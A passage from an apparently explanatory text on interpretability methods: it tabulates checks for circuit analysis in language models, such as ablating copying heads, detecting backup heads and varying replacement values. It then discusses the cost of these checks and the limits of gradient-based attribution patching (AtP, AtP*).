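| Remove the copying heads, then each other head as well | Missing backup heads | Two shared runs, then two per candidate |
| Use prompts where the copied answer is right and prompts where it is wrong | Calling a suppressing head harmful or truth-seeking | Twice as many prompts |
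| Use a second replacement value | Mistaking spoofing for lost information | Twice as many ablation runs, plus training if the value is optimal |
| Weaken the copied signal in steps | Mistaking a gradual response for a switch | At least one run per later head at each step |
| Search again without the circuit already found | Missing a second circuit | Another full search |

Researchers already run some of these checks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments, then repeats them with mean ablation. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuits they had found in four models and ran the same search on the remaining connections. The second search found almost nothing, which counts against a strong, compact backup circuit. They note that a backup could still involve many more connections, or appear only with other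 prompts or another search objective.

The joint-removal check is practical if the researcher already knows the copying heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, one could treat the 80 shared distraction heads from Zheng and Shi's study as the copying heads. Testing the other 944 by Gong and colleagues' method would take 1,890 runs per prompt, while pairing each of them with one copying head at a time would take about 75,500. Testing every combination isn't realistic even for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, which have about 67 million combinations.

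Models have far more neurons than attention heads. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, and patching each one takes a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (*AtP*, 2024) therefore first use gradients to estimate the effect of patching every component, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. They then patch only the components with the largest estimates.

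A gradient estimate extrapolates from a tiny change to a large one, so it can miss a backup head that switches on only after a large drop in the copying head's output. Suppose the backup head in the example works this way, while the suppressing head responds in proportion to the copying head. The estimated effect of removing the copying head would then be −1.8, but the true effect is −1.0.

Estimates can also be much too small when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. To reduce this risk, the improved method, AtP*, recalculates the gradient with one layer's contribution left out at a time and averages the absolute values of the results. This adds about one backward pass per layer. In the example, leaving out the suppressing head's layer would give −3.0.

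Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the components with low estimates, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect they missed. The limit applies to the effect of patching one component while the rest of the model is intact. The backup head in the example has zero effect by that measure, so even a very low limit wouldn't rule out a head like it.
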